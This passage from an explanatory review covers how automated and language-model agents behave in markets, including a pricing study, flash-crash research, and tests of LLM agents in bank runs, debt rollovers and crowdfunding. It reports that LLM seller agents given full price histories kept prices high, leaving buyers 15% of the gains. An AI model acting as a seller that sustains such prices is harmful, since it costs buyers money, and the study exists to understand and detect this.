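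In another simulation, three brokers could choose which categories of news to sell as well as what to charge. The most popular niche attracted competitors until its price fell, and then some brokers moved to other niches. During these price wars, sometimes no broker served readers who wanted less popular categories. The market was calmer when brokers searched less thoroughly for the most profitable move. If they considered only a few possible changes at a time, they could settle into separate niches for long periods before another price war began.

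### Language models as sellers

The information that language-model agents receive greatly affects whether they cut prices or keep them high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of running such agents in a market where two sellers offer the same product. The cheaper seller gets every sale, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the market. In a single round, competition should push the price close to cost.

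In one set-up, each agent chose a price every period after reading the full price history, including its rival's prices. In the other, each agent saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose the probabilities of charging different prices. When two agents with full histories competed, they kept prices high, and buyers received 15% of the total gain from trade. When both agents saw only summaries, prices fell close to cost and buyers received 95%.

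To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a second market, where the products differed. It made little difference whether the agent chose one price or a set of probabilities. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each removed roughly half of the price increase above the competitive level. These sizes are approximate because each variation had five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

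Giving one agent less information did not always bring prices down to the competitive range, which ended at about 0.11. In one run, a full-history agent held its price at the maximum of 0.36, while its rival, which could also see current prices, matched it most of the time and otherwise undercut it by one step. When Bichler and colleagues hid the first agent's prices from the rival, the rival learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. The market then cycled repeatedly between high prices and undercutting, with an average price of 0.26.

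Adding sellers produced no clear pattern either. Three full-history agents kept undercutting each other and then raising their prices again, while four stayed at the maximum price from period 74 onwards. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed and larger markets only once, so chance may explain the difference. A regulator looking for stable prices would have preferred the four-seller market, even though buyers did worst there.

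### Fast trading and financial ecology

Financial markets provide evidence from trading programs in use. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched millisecond-scale records of US stock prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for crashes and spikes. They counted a crash if a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upward.

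Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 of these events, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. Many were too quick for a person to react to. Even a chess grandmaster, they note, needs about 0.65 seconds to recognise checkmate. They explain the events with a model in which many fast programs share a small number of strategies, so they often trade in the same direction at once, a form of herding.

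Price records alone can't establish that explanation, because they don't identify who traded or why. A price can also drop in milliseconds when one large sell order uses up all the nearby offers to buy. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed similar crashes mainly to market rules and to the aggressive use of orders that can sweep through the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere.

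*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, 2018) later used records that showed which trades involved high-frequency traders. It found that these traders on average dampened sharp movements in a single stock by trading against them, but tended to add to the pressure when several stocks moved sharply at once. It found little evidence that they caused the movements. But it examined ten-second intervals, so it doesn't settle what caused the much faster events that Johnson and colleagues counted.

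Researchers can use a model to test a possible cause by changing one part of the market at a time. In *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (2021), Maarten Scholl, Anisoara Calinescu and Doyne Farmer treat the money invested in each trading strategy as the population of a species. Value investors buy shares that look cheap, trend followers buy shares whose prices are rising, and noise traders trade partly at random. The return on each strategy depends on the amounts invested in all three.

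Scholl and colleagues calculated a community matrix for this market. When prices were efficient, meaning that no strategy had an advantage over the others, more money in any one strategy raised the returns of the other two. Without random variation in returns, the market would slowly approach efficiency. With variation as large as in real markets, investors couldn't easily tell which strategy was better, and the market spent long periods away from efficiency. Changes in the mix of strategies could therefore make prices more volatile without any outside shock. The model includes only three strategies, however, and can't show how much of the volatility in real markets comes from such changes.

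### Bank runs and failed loans

Financial systems can also collapse when agents expect the same bad outcome. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven language models in three situations where the group could succeed only if most participants put money in or kept it there.

- In the bank run, 15 depositors decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank paid them from cash and then by selling assets early at a loss, so each withdrawal could leave less for those who stayed.
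- In the debt rollover, eight lenders had made loans that came due at different times over seven rounds. Each could demand repayment or extend the loan, but most of the borrower's own assets would pay out only later.
- In the crowdfunding project, 15 backers could each pledge one unit. The project needed 14 units to launch, and backers got their money back if it failed.

All the agents in a run used the same model. They could not communicate or see each other's individual choices, and the public figures were one round old. Nobody told them to cause a failure. Each model played each situation five times, and 77% of the bank runs and 83% of the debt rollovers ended in failure. Only 23% of the crowdfunding projects failed, probably because a backer who hesitated did not harm those who had already pledged.

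Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for agents to commit. Under *paid offers*, the bank, borrower or founder promised money to agents who agreed to stay. Under *agreements*, it asked agents to stay without payment, and they could leave after one round's notice. Under *coalitions*, participants organised themselves, could see how much other members had committed, and had to give notice before leaving. The simulation enforced every commitment. The table shows how many runs out of five succeeded for each model.

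| Model | Bank: none | Bank: paid | Bank: agreement | Bank: coalition | Debt: none | Debt: paid | Debt: agreement | Debt: coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
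| MiniMax | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Total out of 35 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |

Coalitions saved the bank in every run with the five non-GPT models, but in only one of ten runs with the two GPT models. DeepSeek agents never brought down a bank as depositors, but as lenders they always bankrupted the borrower unless they could form a coalition. A model that behaves safely in one kind of financial system may therefore fail in another that looks similar.

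In crowdfunding, paid offers raised the number of successful launches from 27 to 34 out of 35, and either unpaid method raised it to 30. The difference between the paid and unpaid methods came from Claude Sonnet, whose backers always launched the project when the founder paid for commitments and never launched it without payment.

Payment was less effective in the other two situations because the troubled institution had to provide the money. Promised payments counted as debts, which pushed a weak bank closer to failure, so it made fewer offers. On average, depositors committed 8.9 units under paid offers, 10.2 under agreements and 11.9 under coalitions.

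Timing also seemed to matter. Of the 29 debt rollovers that failed without any commitment method, 26 failed before the borrower's first assets paid out. Across the commitment methods, runs in which agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This doesn't show that early commitments caused the success. They lock money in and may reassure others, but agents that were already calm would also have been more likely to commit.

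The failure rates are not forecasts for real banks. Fu and colleagues chose financial conditions in which failure was possible but avoidable, though the bank still failed in most runs when they made conditions more favourable. Agents also reported a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw the action at random, so even small doubts could lead to withdrawals. An agent that reported a 5% chance in each of the 12 rounds would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, whereas the same agent might have stayed throughout if asked for a yes or no.
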